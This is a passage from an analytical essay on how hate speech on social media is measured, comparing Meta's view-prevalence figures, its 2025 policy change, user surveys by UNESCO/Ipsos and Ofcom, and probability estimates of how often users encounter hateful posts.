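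The reply is sound as an answer about exposure, because a hateful post that stays up at the bottom of everyone's feed does less harm than one that reaches a million people before a moderator deletes it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) made much the same argument three years before the leak, so the company didn't invent it in response. The weakness is that only the platform can sample its views, whereas outsiders can count its removals, at least roughly.

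The leaked estimates also suggest that removal did little to keep prevalence low. If automated removal prevented about 4% of the views that hateful posts would otherwise have had, prevalence without it would have been about 0.052% instead of 0.05%. The real effect may have been larger, since a post deleted immediately has no views to count. Still, the low rate would have to be mostly due to other causes, such as platforms ranking hateful posts lower or most people posting about other things.

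### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to drop many of the company's limits on what people could say about immigration, gender and similar subjects, Information Age reported. The rewritten policy lets users call gay and transgender people mentally ill, for example. Meta also stopped searching automatically for most hate speech and now relies more on users' reports, keeping automated searches mainly for severe violations such as terrorism and child exploitation. Zuckerberg said this change meant catching "less bad stuff" but also making fewer wrongful removals.

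When a platform narrows its rules on hateful content, the prevalence it reports can fall even if users' feeds stay the same. Suppose 20 views in every 100,000 are of posts that break the old rules, and the new rules permit the posts behind six of those views. The published figure drops from 0.020% to 0.014%. If views of the newly permitted posts then double, 26 views in 100,000 would break the old rules, but the published figure would stay at 0.014%.

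Meta's actual figure stayed about the same. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that bullying and harassment, which Meta measures separately, became slightly more prevalent on Facebook in early 2025, and that the company attributed this to a spike in March. A flat rate under narrower rules could mean that the newly permitted posts had never drawn many views, or that views of posts still against the rules rose enough to make up for those no longer counted.

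The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly eight million comments on Facebook posts by US lawmakers from the six months before and the six months after Meta changed its speech rules. It used an AI system to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

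Applying the same rules to both periods rules out the change of definition as the cause. An increase in commenting could explain the rise in hateful comments by itself only if about 81% of all the comments came from the second period. A better objection is that a new president took office in the same month, and lawmakers might have drawn more abuse under any moderation policy. The study also counts comments rather than views. Comments under politicians' posts are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so hate speech there could have quadrupled without noticeably changing the worldwide rate.

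The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram handles reports. In January and February 2026 its researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts that they judged to break the rules, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News (2026). This is weak evidence about exposure, since the researchers picked the material themselves and some of it may have had few viewers. The test is relevant to Meta's new approach, which depends on acting on user reports.

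Meta reported acting on 5.8 million hateful items on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. On Instagram, the number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. When the commissioner asked for a plausible explanation, Good answered "I truly don't know", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

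The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues that removals could fall so far without prevalence changing only if Meta had been removing huge amounts of material that nobody would have seen, or if its metric fails to capture what users see. The first possibility is more plausible than the institute allows. Some of the posts no longer being removed are allowed under the new rules, and some of the earlier removals were probably mistakes. As for the rest, if removal had been preventing only 4% of hateful views, as the leaked estimates suggest, cutting it by 79% would raise prevalence from 0.020% to about 0.021%. The published figure would reach 0.03% only if removal had been preventing about a quarter of hateful views.

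The steady figure is therefore poor evidence that the change did no harm, because a modest increase in hate speech would probably not alter it. Meta could check for such an increase by having reviewers label one sample of views under both the old and new rules, and publishing the results to three decimal places.

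## Surveys that ask users what they have seen

UNESCO and Ipsos' *Survey on the impact of online disinformation and hate speech* (2023) found that two thirds of users often encounter hate speech. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was drawing up guidelines on regulating platforms and wanted to know what the public thought. In August and September 2023, Ipsos questioned about 8,000 adults online, 500 in each of 16 countries that expected a national election in 2024. It set quotas for gender, age, occupation, region and market size so that each sample would resemble the country's internet users.

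Ipsos told respondents that hate speech can appear on social networks, in comments under articles and in instant messages, and that it can target individuals or groups such as ethnic minorities, LGBT+ people and people with disabilities. It then asked how often they "come across online content that seems like hate speech". On average, 26% answered very often, 41% fairly often, 27% not very often and 6% never.

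The 67% is therefore the share of internet users who answered "often", as HateDay reported. The summary at the front of the survey document wrongly gives it as the share who have encountered hate speech at all, which was 94%. The summary also gives 74% for people under 35, which is presumably the share of them who answered "often".

| Country | Very often | Fairly often | Often (total) | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
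| India | 45% | 40% | 85% | 5% |
| Bangladesh | 30% | 54% | 84% | 4% |
| South Africa | 41% | 38% | 79% | 2% |
| Croatia | 27% | 46% | 73% | 3% |
| Indonesia | 23% | 50% | 73% | 4% |
| El Salvador | 32% | 38% | 70% | 3% |
| Dominican Republic | 37% | 32% | 69% | 3% |
| Ghana | 30% | 38% | 68% | 6% |
| Algeria | 29% | 38% | 67% | 6% |
| Senegal | 21% | 46% | 67% | 7% |
| Mexico | 26% | 39% | 65% | 7% |
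| Romania | 19% | 45% | 64% | 5% |
| Ukraine | 15% | 44% | 59% | 2% |
| United States | 18% | 37% | 55% | 10% |
| Belgium | 13% | 38% | 51% | 12% |
| Austria | 10% | 32% | 42% | 12% |

The 67% average gives Croatia the same weight as India. Weighting by population would raise it to about 77%, because more than half of the people in the 16 countries live in India.

People in poorer countries were more likely to answer "often", with an average of 75% in the five least developed countries and 57% in the five most developed. People in the least developed countries rely more on social media for news, so they may see more hate speech. They may also tend to choose stronger answers, since they were more likely to say that they often read deliberate falsehoods on social media.

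The survey results match the Twitter samples only loosely. Hateful tweets were more common in India than in the United States, and Indians were more likely than Americans to answer "often". But hateful tweets were rarer in the Indonesian-language sample than in the US sample, even though 73% of Indonesians answered "often", against 55% of Americans. The comparison is weak because the samples cover one day of text on one platform, while the survey asked about the whole internet. Still, it doesn't support using the survey to rank countries by how much hate speech people post.

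The answer scale also had no middle option. Someone who sees hate speech now and then had to choose between "fairly often", which counts towards the 67%, and "not very often", which doesn't. Ipsos didn't define these answers by a number of times or a period, so the same answer may have meant twice a day to one person and twice a month to another.

### How the question changes the answer

Several other surveys also found a figure of two thirds, but they measured something else. In *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*, Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) report that 67% of the 1,067 British adults they surveyed for the Alan Turing Institute in January 2023 had at some time seen content they considered harmful. In a 2023 report by the same team, the share among young adults was nine in ten.

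Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveys more than 7,000 internet users twice a year. In June 2025, 66% of adults said they had come across at least one of 41 potential harms in the previous four weeks, according to Ofcom's *Online Nations Report 2025*. The list includes hateful content, scams and unwelcome friend requests.

Campaign groups also surveyed 7,000 users of Meta's platforms in 2025, after the company relaxed its speech rules. According to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened Hateful Conduct Policy*, 66% of respondents said they had witnessed harmful content, which the groups defined as direct attacks on people over a protected characteristic. The result doesn't describe Meta's users in general, because the respondents were mainly women and LGBTQ people, as UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) acknowledges.

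Two other surveys asked about hate specifically. For Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 4,443 UK adults in February 2026. Parikh and Ong's *Where You Find Hate on Social Media* (2026) reports on a much smaller survey of undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

| Survey | Respondents | What the question covered | Period | Share who had seen it |
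|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO and Ipsos, 2023 | 8,000 internet users in 16 countries | content that seems like hate speech | none given | 67% often, 94% at all |
| Bright and colleagues, 2023 | 1,067 UK adults | content they consider harmful | ever | 67% |
| Ofcom, June 2025 | 7,340 UK adults | anything upsetting, with no list | four weeks | 37% |
| The same | the same | any of 41 listed harms | four weeks | 66% |
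| The same | the same | "hateful, offensive or discriminatory content", one of the 41 | four weeks | 26% |
| Ofcom, February 2026 | 4,443 UK adults | hateful content | one year | 77%, with 58% seeing it every week |
| Parikh and Ong, 2024 | 134 UCLA undergraduates | hate speech | one month | 80% |
| UltraViolet, 2025 | 7,000 Meta users, mainly women and LGBTQ people | attacks over a protected characteristic | since January 2025 for targets | 66%, with over 25% targeted |

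Ofcom's 2026 survey shows most clearly how the period asked about affects the answer, because the same people answered about the same kind of content. In that survey, 77% reported seeing hate online over the whole year, and 58% reported seeing it every week. Most people who see any hate online in a year therefore see it regularly, or feel that they do.

The format of the question makes a larger difference. If 58% of adults see hate every week, at least 58% must see it in any four weeks, but only 26% picked it from Ofcom's list eight months earlier. Even if the 58% refers only to people who had seen some hate that year, it is about 45% of all adults. Hate may have become more common between the two surveys, but Ofcom's figure had barely changed in a year and would have had to roughly double in eight months to explain the gap.

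It seems more likely that people working through 41 items tick a few and move on, while people answering a whole survey about hate try harder to remember what they have seen. Some people given the 41 items may also have reported what they saw under a different item, such as misogynistic content, which 20% picked. Between 26% and 46% picked at least one of the two items, depending on how many picked both.

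The choice of term also affects the results, though not always in the expected direction. The Turing figure is ten points lower than Ofcom's 77%, even though "harmful" covers more than "hateful" and "ever" covers more than a year. Some people evidently see hateful posts without thinking of them as harmful, or remember fewer of them when they aren't given examples.

Question wording can even change the direction of a trend. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of UK adults who said something online had upset them in the past four weeks rose from 31% to 37%. In the same survey, the share who picked at least one harm from a list fell from 68% to 66%. Ofcom suggests that news coverage of online safety may have made people more sensitive, which would affect answers to the open question about being upset more than choices from the list.

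Ofcom withdrew all the results from the third round of its survey. According to *Experiences of using online services* (2024), checks found errors in the questionnaire design that affected the survey's measures of encountering harmful content.

### Witnesses, targets and targeted groups

Far more people witness abuse than receive it, because an insult in a comment thread may have one target and thousands of readers. In the survey of Meta users, 66% had witnessed attacks and just over a quarter had been targets of hate or harassment. A 2021 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Bright and colleagues, found that 41% of Americans had experienced online harassment. That category includes stalking and physical threats for any reason, so the figure doesn't show how many had been targets of hate speech.

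Witnesses to hate speech can also be its targets. A UCLA student from an immigrant family said of content about separating immigrant families: "I felt like they were saying it should happen to all of us." Most questionnaires would count this student as a witness because the post named nobody. Counting only direct targets would leave out much of what makes hate speech different from ordinary insults.

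Members of targeted groups report seeing more of it than other people do. The figures below come from Ofcom's two surveys.

| Content and period | Targeted group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content, four weeks | lesbian, gay and bisexual: 49% | heterosexual: 23% |
| Hateful content, four weeks | minority ethnic: 34% | White: 24% |
| Homophobic content, one year | LGBTQ+: 78% | others: 47% |
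| Transphobic content, one year | LGBTQ+: 78% | others: 50% |
| Racist content, one year | minority ethnic: 69% | others: 57% |
| Sexist content, one year | women: 61% | men: 53% |

Ofcom warns that age explains part of the first gap, because 49% of the lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were under 35, compared with 23% of the heterosexual ones. But age can't explain much of the gap. If sexual orientation made no difference within each age band, then for 49% of one group and 23% of the other to have seen hateful content, every adult under 35 would need to have seen it and no older adult could have.

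What remains could have several causes. Gay users may follow more accounts that attract abuse, or a ranking algorithm may respond to their interest in gay rights by showing them hostile posts on the subject along with friendly ones. Gay users may also recognise coded insults that other people scroll past. Researchers can't use a survey to distinguish between these explanations, and only the second involves the algorithm.

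Surveys can, however, pick up changes that a single prevalence rate hides. The share of UK adults who told Ofcom they had seen hateful content was 26% in both June 2024 and June 2025. But among people who had encountered hate, bullying, abuse or threats, the share who said the content targeted asylum seekers rose from 19% to 30%, and the share who said it targeted ethnicity rose from 35% to 48%. Public argument about immigration was intense during this period, and the coverage may have made people more alert to such posts. If the change is real, Meta's worldwide figure would be very unlikely to show it.

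### Where people saw it and what they meant

Ofcom asked people what they were doing when they last came across any of the 41 potential harms. 36% said they were scrolling through a feed, 22% were reading or writing comments, 11% were watching something they had chosen and 8% were watching something that played automatically. Ofcom's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* draws on online discussions with 75 adults in autumn 2025. Participants described such content as hard to avoid and often part of their daily scrolling.

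This is weak evidence that the algorithm is responsible. People spend a lot of time scrolling, so they would see much of everything there, and some of the posts come from accounts they follow. The answers cover scams and fake images as well as hate. A better measure would be harms per hour in each part of an app. Ofcom approximates this by comparing platforms. X was the third most common place where people had encountered their latest potential harm, although they spent the least time on it of the five platforms named most often.

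In 2025 the UCLA researchers asked students to describe the last hate speech they had seen, and 100 did. Instagram accounted for 45% of the mentions and TikTok for 36%, which may reflect which apps students use more than how hateful each one is. The students' reasons for calling something hate speech included slurs and dehumanising remarks about minorities, which nearly any definition would cover. But some described mockery of people's weight, which HateDay's annotators would probably have labelled offensive rather than hateful. One mentioned news clips on Reddit of politicians "spreading hate speech". An annotator would have judged the post, which might have been a neutral news report, rather than the politicians' words.

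None of these surveys collected the posts that people had in mind, so nobody can check how many would meet a written definition of hate speech. The researchers also didn't measure how many other posts each person had scrolled past, so even an accurate memory of ten hateful posts in a week can't be converted into a share of the feed.

### Meta's survey of Instagram users

Meta has surveyed Instagram users with similar questions, and it also publishes view prevalence for Instagram. The survey became public largely through Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Internal slides about the survey later became a court exhibit.

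In those slides, Meta (2024) calls it the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey and says it ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. Staff sent it to a random sample of Instagram users and asked each about five problems, drawn at random from 22. One question was whether the user had ever witnessed discrimination on Instagram over some aspect of who people are, such as their race, sexuality, religion or gender. Respondents could answer yes, in the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; or no.

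The question is broader than Meta's definition of hate speech. A user could reasonably say yes after watching a video of a shopkeeper refusing to serve a gay couple, even if the person who posted it was protesting the refusal.

Among users under 16, 26% said they had witnessed identity-based hostility against someone in the past week. UPI (2023) reports this figure in wording that could suggest the users were the targets, but the Wall Street Journal's description, quoted in ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*, makes it clear that they had witnessed the hostility, which fits the question in the slides. Older users generally reported less of everything. On the hate question, the highest and lowest rates among age groups differed by 19.5 percentage points.

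Meta's first published figure for hate speech on Instagram, 0.02% of views, covers July to September 2021, a quarter that began while the survey was running. It can't be compared directly with the 26%, which is a share of users. UPI reports a similar comparison for bullying, in which users were 100 times more likely to report witnessing it than Meta's statistics implied. That comparison would be informative only if whoever calculated it first converted views into users.

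Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a better argument for a gap between the two measures. He said that Meta's definition of prevalence is too narrow to capture what distresses people. He recalled that during his first period at the company, well over 90% of the problems users reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers called most intense, the content looked harmless to staff. These figures are old and cover all kinds of problems, but they show how a reviewer who sees a post without its context can miss what it meant to the person who received it.

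Meta partly accepts this in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), which gives the example of a sexual insult that passes as a greeting between close friends but can do harm when it comes from anyone else. The company says its prevalence figure for bullying therefore relies partly on user reports. Hate speech usually takes less context to identify, since a stranger can recognise a slur against a whole religion, but coded insults are also hard to judge without context.

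Bejar testified that 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience every week, that 1% of them reported the content, and that 2% of those got it taken down. Those rates imply about one removal for every 10,000 users. The 51% appears to be the share of respondents, 51.6% in the slides, who had met at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The survey's full list of 22 problems included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so the figure does not measure hostility. It also understates how many people had at least one of the 22 problems, because each respondent was asked about only five.

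Some of the early results were also too high. Bejar testified that the share of users aged 13 to 15 who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week was initially 24.4%, and that Meta's researchers revised it to 13%. The initial figure for being bullied was 21.8%, while the slides show 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls, so the revision probably affected the whole survey. The Journal reported the finding on identity-based hostility alongside the revised 13%, which suggests that this finding had already been corrected.

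Only one result in the slides is relevant to recommendations. Staff asked who was responsible for 12 of the problems, and for each one, at least 64.9% of respondents did not know the account. Fewer than 10% of those who had seen identity-based discrimination knew the person offline. Instagram recommending hostile posts from strangers could explain this pattern, but comment threads under popular posts could also produce it, and people follow many accounts whose owners they have never met.

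Meta has replied that such surveys don't measure what is on the platform. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a March 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said a 2021 survey's figure on explicit images came from users' accounts of their experiences, not a review of posts. When New Mexico cited Meta's internal documents in a child safety lawsuit, the company accused the state of using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", Fortune (2024) reported.

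Stone's distinction is correct, and the revision of the early results supports Mosseri's point about self-reports. But Meta's staff sampled users at random and asked only about the past week, so this survey is more precise than most public ones. Even if the true rate of identity-based hostility were half what users reported, about one in eight Instagram users under 16 would have seen such hostility in a week.

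## How often a user would meet hate at these rates

In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues multiplied their average rate of 0.29% by 200 tweets a day and estimated that a user would see 0.59 hateful tweets a day, or roughly one every two days, and a violent one about every three weeks. They based the 200 tweets on a usage statistic of 34 minutes a day on Twitter, at about six tweets a minute. The estimate also assumes a chronological feed in which hateful tweets are as common as among all tweets in the user's language.

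Most people read mainly in one language, so the average over eight languages describes few of them. The estimate is 0.21 hateful tweets a day for someone who reads only Portuguese and 1.21 for someone who reads only French.

### From a rate to a share of users

Surveys count people, so a comparison with them needs reach. If a share p of posts is hateful, the chance that any one post is harmless is 1 − p. The chance that n posts are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as each post is an independent draw. Everyone else sees at least one hateful post:

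reach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0029, about 98% of people who read 200 posts a day (1,400 a week) would see at least one hateful post in a week. Among people who read 20 posts a day (140 a week), about 33% would. The table shows the formula's results for each language's rate.

| Language | Hateful tweets a day, at 200 tweets | Weekly reach at 200 tweets a day | Weekly reach at 20 tweets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
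| French | 1.21 | over 99.9% | 57% |
| Turkish | 1.01 | 99.9% | 51% |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 99% | 36% |
| Arabic | 0.51 | 97% | 30% |
| German | 0.49 | 97% | 29% |
| English | 0.39 | 93% | 24% |
| Indonesian | 0.25 | 82% | 16% |
| Portuguese | 0.21 | 78% | 14% |

The formula can also show how many posts people would have to read for a survey result to be right. In 2026, 58% of UK adults told Ofcom that they see hate weekly. At the English rate, reading 64 posts a day would be enough for that share of users to see a hateful post in any given week. On the lower reading of Ofcom's figure, 45%, it would take 44 posts a day. Seeing one every single week would take more than these estimates. At the US rate of 0.17%, 31 posts a day would account for the 80% of UCLA students who had seen hate speech in a month.

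These are modest amounts of reading for people who use social media daily. Both surveys are consistent with the samples of tweets, and their results can be explained without any effect from recommendation algorithms.

### If a few users see most of it

The estimates so far assume that every feed has the same share of hateful posts, which is unrealistic. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of behavioural research by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated among a narrow fringe strongly motivated to seek it out. Hate speech may well follow the same pattern.

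Suppose a tenth of users receive 80% of all views of hateful posts, and everyone still reads 1,400 posts a week. The feeds of that tenth would be 2.3% hateful, or 32 hateful posts a week, and practically all of these users would see at least one. Everyone else's feeds would be 0.064% hateful, or slightly under one post a week, and 59% of these users would see at least one. Overall, about 63% of users would see a hateful post in a given week. The average across all users would still be four a week, although neither group's average would be close to that.

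The 80% figure is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. If the same tenth received 98% of the hateful views, weekly reach would be only 18%.

There is some evidence on how unevenly users are exposed to toxic content, a much broader category than hate speech. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied active Hindi-language users of an Indian app resembling TikTok and used a classifier to score the posts they viewed. Users with ordinary personalised feeds viewed an average of 19 toxic posts in a month. The average was 38 for those who had previously seen the most toxic content and 10 for those who had seen the least, a gap of about fourfold, compared with 36 to 1 in the illustration. But the extremes within each group don't show up in averages, and hate speech is probably more concentrated than ordinary rudeness.

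Hateful posts also tend to cluster, for instance in one thread, which violates the assumption of independent draws. If they always came in threes, the user who reads 1,400 posts a week would see about 1.4 clusters instead of four separate posts, and the chance of seeing any in a week would drop from 98% to 74%.

### The same calculation with Facebook's rate

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022) put hate speech at two in every 10,000 views on Facebook, or 0.02%. A user with 200 views a day would see hate speech an average of once every 25 days. If exposure were even, 24% of such users would see it at least once in a week, and 70% would in 30 days. If a tenth of users received 80% of it, the weekly share would be 14%. At the rate that Kantor reported for 2020, 0.10–0.11%, the weekly share would have been 75–79% with even exposure.

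If 0.02% of views on Facebook are of hate speech, users would need about 620 views a day for 58% of them to see any in a week. Ofcom asked about everything people do online, so its respondents may have seen the hateful content outside Facebook. But if a similar share of Facebook users reported seeing hate on Facebook itself, they would have to be scrolling a great deal, counting posts that Meta's rules allow, or seeing violations that Meta's reviewers miss.

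Instagram's figures allow a closer comparison. In a 2021 Meta survey, 26% of users under 16 said they had witnessed identity-based hostility in the past week. That is 1,300 times Instagram's published hate speech rate of 0.02% of views. The two figures are consistent if users under 16 each saw about 215 items a day, which takes 36 minutes at six items a minute, and hateful items were spread evenly among them. If a tenth of these users received 80% of the hateful views, each user would have had to see about 630 items a day, which is less plausible for the average teenager. The survey's broad wording probably accounts for some of the 26%.

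The 0.29% and 0.02% rates come from different platforms with different rules, and much of what people view on Facebook is photos and family news rather than argument. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't show that ranking hides most hate speech.

### What counts as often, and what amplification would add

Amplification enters the calculation as a multiplier, A, so the expected number of hateful posts is A × p × n.

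Ipsos didn't define "often", so the last column of the table uses an arbitrary threshold of seven hateful posts a week. The values of A are also illustrative, because audits and experiments have measured amplification mostly for divisive or toxic content. The table uses the audit's average rate and assumes 200 posts a day and evenly distributed exposure.

| A | Hateful posts a day | Users who see at least one a week | Users who see at least seven a week |
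|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 98% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 | 1.18 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 2.94 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Amplification hardly changes the share of users who see at least one hateful post a week, because nearly everyone who reads this much would see one anyway. It has a large effect on the share who see seven. Most users would therefore see some hate speech even without an algorithm, at least if they read a lot of posts and unless exposure is extremely concentrated. Amplification might still be needed to explain why most users see it often.

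Whether amplification is needed to explain the 67% in the UNESCO and Ipsos survey depends on how many hateful posts a week people count as "often". With no amplification, 77% of these users would see at least three a week and 58% would see at least four. The survey figure falls between the two, so if people answer "often" at three or four a week, amplification isn't needed to explain that result either. If they mean daily, explaining it takes an amplification ratio of nearly 2.

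The results change if exposure is concentrated. If a tenth of users receive 80% of the hateful views, about 10% of users see seven or more a week whether A is 1 or 2. The heavily exposed tenth already see that many when A is 1, while everyone else goes from one a week to two. Even when A is 5, only about a quarter of users see seven or more. With exposure this uneven, no plausible amount of amplification would make two thirds of users see hate daily, so people would have to be using "often" loosely or counting more things as hate.

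A broader definition of hate raises the count substantially. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues included attacks on political groups and found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, which is two a day for someone who reads 200. The audit's narrower definition gives 0.49 a day. For a German reader, broadening the definition therefore has about the same effect as an amplification ratio of 4 would.

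| What the user counts | Share of content | Number a day, at 200 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Violent hate speech | 0.025% | 0.05 |
| Hate speech under Twitter's policy | 0.29% | 0.59 |
| Hate speech including attacks on political groups | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| Hate speech and offensive content | at least 2.5% | at least 5 |
| Toxic content | about 7% | 14 |

The fourth row follows from HateDay's finding that offensive tweets were at least 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in every group. The last row comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), for which Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For about half of them, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, removing 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

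The 7% figure is a high estimate of toxic content. The cut-off was low, roughly where three in ten raters would call a text toxic. The extension also hid the harmless comments attached to a toxic post, and it opened the folded sections where Twitter puts nastier replies. Even at half that rate, a user would see seven toxic posts a day, and anyone who considers them hate could truthfully report seeing it "very often".

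### How many posts people see, and which ones

The figure of 200 posts a day is fairly realistic for Twitter. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of news on Twitter/X, used a browser extension to record what 243 US users saw in late 2023. They averaged 1,306 tweets in an ordinary week, or 187 a day, not counting what they saw on their phones. But participants had to use the site in their main browser at least a few times a week, so they were keener than the average user.

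Only a third of those tweets, about 62 a day, appeared in the two main feeds. The rest were on profiles, the Explore page and other parts of the site. At the audit's rate, a user would see one hateful tweet in the feeds every five or six days on average, and 72% of users would see at least one in a given week. The rate in the other two thirds is unknown, though replies to a controversial tweet are an obvious place to find hate speech.

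The speed of six tweets a minute also looks right. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recorded over 11 million pieces of content in 30,000 hours of use, or about six a minute. People get through far fewer posts on video apps. The users with personalised feeds in the Indian study viewed 247 posts in a month, about eight a day. If 0.29% of those were hateful, only 51% of users would see at least one.

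Ranking can affect n as well as A. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* found that people assigned to the ranked feed for a week loaded about 709 more tweets than when they were assigned to the chronological one. At a rate of 0.29%, that would add about two hateful tweets a week even if ranking didn't favour hateful tweets. An audit that compares only the shares of hateful content in the two feeds would miss this increase.

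The weakest assumption is that hateful tweets get an average number of views. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) tracked the view counts of 21,685 tweets for about half an hour after posting. The mean was 46 views but the median was 7, and 16% of the tweets had none. The most-viewed tweet had 43,870, over 4% of all views in the sample.

At the audit's rate, about 63 of those tweets would be hateful. If each got the median 7 views, hateful tweets would make up only 0.044% of views. A user who reads 200 tweets a day would then see one every 11 days, and 46% of such users would see at least one in a week. If the most-viewed tweet were hateful, hateful tweets would make up more than 4% of views, although each person who saw that tweet might see no other hateful tweet. The estimate of 0.59 a day could therefore be several times too high or too low, and finding out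 which would require view counts for the hateful tweets.

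## What people notice, remember and call hateful

The calculations so far assume that users identify hate speech as annotators would, recognising every hateful post on their screens and counting nothing else. Real users skim, and most have never read a definition of hate speech. Both facts affect survey answers, sometimes in opposite directions.

### What users call hateful

While preparing a survey about toxic comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked Americans what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful". Of the 74 people who gave usable answers, 55% mentioned insults or demeaning language, and about 40% mentioned racism, hate speech or attacks on identity. Some who wrote "insulting" may have meant insults to a group, but many people evidently use "hateful" for posts that HateDay's annotators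 would have labelled offensive.

In the main survey, 17,280 Americans rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan for toxicity, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed to some extent about 85% of the comments, although the researchers had deliberately chosen many borderline ones. Other things being equal, the odds that a rater called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if the rater identified as LGBTQ+. If 50% of other raters would call a comment toxic, about 62% of LGBTQ+ raters would. This difference in judgment may partly explain why members of targeted groups report seeing more hate.

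Even trained annotators disagree about far more tweets than they label hateful. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues had annotators practise until they largely agreed, and all three then gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets. They disagreed on the other 6.6%, about nine times the share that was finally labelled hateful, though many of these disagreements were probably about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral.

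Showing people a definition of hate speech can change how much of it they report seeing. *Measuring Hate* (2023) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 about what they had seen online, and showed half of them the European Union's definition of hate speech first. The two halves reported different levels of exposure.

Counting offensive posts as hate would close much of the gap between the samples and the surveys. Someone who counted both offensive and hateful tweets in HateDay would find 3.5 times as much hate as the annotators did in French, and 20 times as much in Portuguese. The table applies the French ratio, the lowest at 2.5 offensive tweets per hateful one, to HateDay's average rate. It assumes that exposure is even and that ranking has no effect.

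| What the user counts as hate | Share of posts | Users who see at least three a week, at 20 posts a day | The same, at 200 posts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech under Twitter's policy | 0.29% | 1% | 77% |
| Hate speech including attacks on political groups | 0.7% | 8% | over 99% |
| The same, plus half of offensive posts | 1.6% | 38% | over 99.9% |
| The same, plus all offensive posts | 2.5% | 67% | over 99.9% |

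The definition of hate speech matters most for people who read few posts. Someone who sees 20 posts a day would see hate speech under Twitter's policy about once every two and a half weeks, but would see three or four posts a week that meet the broadest definition, "hateful or offensive". If people answer "often" when they see at least three a week, about two thirds of even these light readers would do so under the broadest definition, matching the UNESCO and Ipsos survey without any effect from an algorithm.

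Few people probably use a definition that broad, since hardly anyone would call "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" hate speech. Counting half of offensive posts seems more realistic, and it brings the estimate for light readers a little over halfway to the survey figure.

### What users notice as they scroll

Users also miss hate speech that is on their screens. In *How social media users perceive different forms of online hate speech* (Schmid, Kümpel and Rieger, 2022), 23 German speakers aged 18 to 67 scrolled through an invented feed while a researcher watched by video call. They thought they were trying out a new, unmoderated platform and didn't know the study was about hate speech. Nine posts, or 11% of the feed, attacked Jews, Muslims, women or LGBTQ people. Afterwards the researcher went back through the feed with each participant and asked about the posts.

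Participants missed much of the hate speech. Only a minority spotted it in comments, because most skipped the comments. They noticed images more than text, and direct attacks more than jokes or stereotypes. Some didn't understand the hateful memes, and others understood them but saw no harm. A 28-year-old woman called an anti-feminist post "quite funny", while a 60-year-old man said that the kind of contempt he saw in the posts had driven him to burnout. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that people are less likely to call a statement hate speech if they agree with it.

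Survey respondents therefore fail to report some of the hate speech that appeared in their feeds, whereas the annotators read every sampled tweet in full, including replies. But what participants did notice could stay with them, especially images, which one man described as "burnt in". A user who sees one swastika and overlooks three snide comments may remember a worse week than a user who notices four mild insults.

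People who often see hate speech may also become less likely to recognise it. In the German study, younger people and heavier users of social media recognised less of the hate speech and reacted less strongly to it. The study had 23 participants, and the heavier users tended to be younger, so Schmid and colleagues couldn't tell whether age or social media use was responsible. The much larger American survey found a similar pattern. For people who regularly witness others being abused online, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.78 times those of other raters. If other raters were evenly split on a comment, these people would have a 44% chance of rating it toxic. Kumar and colleagues suggest desensitisation as a possible reason, which is plausible because people who simply have a high bar for toxicity should report witnessing less of it.

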